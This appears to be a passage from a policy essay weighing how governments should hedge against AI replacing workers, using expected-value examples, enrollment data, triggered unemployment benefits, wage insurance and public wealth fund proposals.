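In the model, adopting AI sooner also brings its gains sooner, so going slowly isn't always better. The fast path is better if full adoption raises labor productivity by at least a further 7.2%, counting the value of people's time outside work. Many forecasters expect a larger increase. But people who leave the labor force wouldn't automatically receive those gains, and the model assumes that other industries have room for everyone who retrains. In the growth models, that assumption fails under near-complete automation.

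### Planning for an outcome that may not happen

A finance minister who thinks AI will probably complement workers should still prepare now for the possibility that it will replace them.

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would avert a loss of 8 if AI replaced workers on a large scale, but would be wasted if AI complemented them. If a minister thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will complement workers, the measure will probably be wasted, but its expected benefit is 20% of 8, or 1.6, which is more than it costs. The expected benefit exceeds the cost whenever the chance of large-scale replacement is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

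The minister can fund both this measure and training. If training costs 1 and brings a benefit of 1.5 when AI complements workers, it is worth funding as long as the probability that AI complements workers is above two-thirds. At a probability of 80%, both measures are worth their cost.

The weak point of this calculation is the 8, which is invented. If the measure works only half as well as hoped, it averts 4, and the break-even probability doubles from 12.5% to 25%. The probability of mass job losses is also hard to derive from the forecasts. Erdil gives a 20% chance of very capable AI before 2029. If only half of such cases led to mass job losses by then, the chance would be 10%, and a measure that lasted only until 2029 wouldn't break even. Based on his median date for full automation, a measure that lasted until 2040 would break even, unless most of the job losses came later. Halving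 the forecasts from Lifland and colleagues gives 17 to 33%, which is above 12.5% even before 2028.

Someone whose view is closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues might put the chance for the next few years below 12.5% and reasonably wait, provided it is possible to act later. Congress can authorize a benefit quickly, but the systems that send it take longer to build. In 2020 Congress gave unemployed Americans a flat extra $600 a week, partly because many states' computers couldn't calculate a share of each person's former pay. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, says the policy problem is fundamentally different depending on whether AI transforms the economy in 3 years or in 20.

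Current job figures don't show how likely a large change is, either. In a separate review of the research, Brookings describes findings on today's labor market as weak signals about the future, because the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in the data and AI keeps improving.

### The cost of reassurance and the cost of alarm

Officials who believe that AI will complement workers will naturally spend money on skills. Training is the centerpiece of the Trump administration's policy on AI and jobs, and compensation for people who lose out makes up only 2.3% of the responses that speakers raised in the parliamentary study. Reassurance may not have caused either of these, because training is popular with voters of all parties and cheaper than income support, so governments might have chosen it anyway. But a government that has told people AI won't replace them would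 find it awkward to ask for money in case it does.

This order of priorities can reasonably be defended. If AI does complement workers, early and generous income support could pay people to stay out of jobs that employers are struggling to fill. Waiting for evidence is also less reckless than it sounds, since Congress passed emergency benefits within weeks in 2020. But waiting relies on job losses being as visible as they were then, and if hiring declined slowly, there would be no clear moment to act.

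Alarm can do harm too, because people choose careers years in advance. In fall 2026, undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12%, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly that fall. Over two years, the computer and information science programs lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students.

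Press coverage linked the fall in computing enrollment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Nobody has shown how much of the fall comes from warnings about AI, from students watching older friends fail to find work, or from something else. Visa rules may have put off foreign students, on whom graduate computing programs depend heavily. Some students may have switched to new degrees in AI or data science that colleges count separately. Enrollment had also grown very quickly before the fall.

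Some caution among these students is sensible, because entry-level postings for developers have fallen. But SIEPR cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026. Students who started college this fall will graduate around 2030, and those who stayed away will have been right if AI writes almost all software by then. If companies need developers, the shortage will be expensive.

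If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the current shortage would be much worse, and it takes over a decade to train a radiologist. False alarms about an occupation therefore do the most damage when training is long and the forecast has no date. A warning would do less damage if it gave a date, a probability and some indication of which tasks AI would take over first.

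### Support that grows with the problem

Some measures cost little if AI complements workers and a lot only if it doesn't, so governments can adopt them without first agreeing on a forecast.

Suppose the measure in the earlier example costs 0.1 to set up, and the government spends the remaining 0.9 only if mass substitution happens. The measure is then worth setting up if the probability of mass substitution is above about 1.4%, because the government loses only 0.1 if it doesn't happen. Few people who have followed AI in 2026 would put the probability lower than that.

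The United States already has a benefit of this kind, Extended Benefits, which adds 13 weeks of unemployment insurance, and in some cases 20, when a state's unemployment is high enough. It would need changes to work for AI. Unemployment must usually also be higher than in recent years, so after a long slump the extra weeks can stop even though jobs haven't returned. Permanent automation would produce that pattern. The trigger also doesn't count people who leave the labor force, so Levy Yeyati's 26% would lower the unemployment rate and could help switch the support off. A better trigger would include the share of adults in work and the rate at which employers hire young people, both of which can be measured with existing data.

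Wage insurance is another option, and Anthropic proposed a form of it in an economic policy framework in June 2026. It pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages when they take a lower-paid job. A clerk who earned $60,000 and now earns $45,000 might get half the gap, or $7,500 a year. Wage insurance encourages people to go back to work and suits a period of ordinary disruption, but it pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

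If AI takes over most work, governments will also have trouble paying for support. Most US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and that revenue shrinks as wages do. Several proposals would instead give people a share of the income from AI. OpenAI has described, without endorsing, a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic's framework includes investment accounts for every American. Other proposals would tax companies on how much AI they use, which would raise money and slow automation but also make useful applications more expensive.

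A fund's payments would adjust to the outcome without anyone having to forecast it. If the fund owned a tenth of all US companies, which together earn roughly $4 trillion a year before tax, and paid out its whole share, each of about 340 million residents would get a little under $1,200 a year. That is too little to replace a wage, but workers won't need a replacement if AI complements them. If automation raised profits tenfold, the same fund would pay each resident almost $12,000 a year.

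The companies proposing these ideas would benefit from a public that accepts AI, and a fund tied to their share price would give voters a reason to oppose regulating them. If a government buys the fund's shares on the stock market, the price already reflects what investors expect from AI, so the fund does well only if AI companies earn more than investors expected. If the government requires companies to hand over shares, as Sanders's staff proposed for workers, the owners will resist, and they will have more money to do so if the government waits until the profits have arrived.
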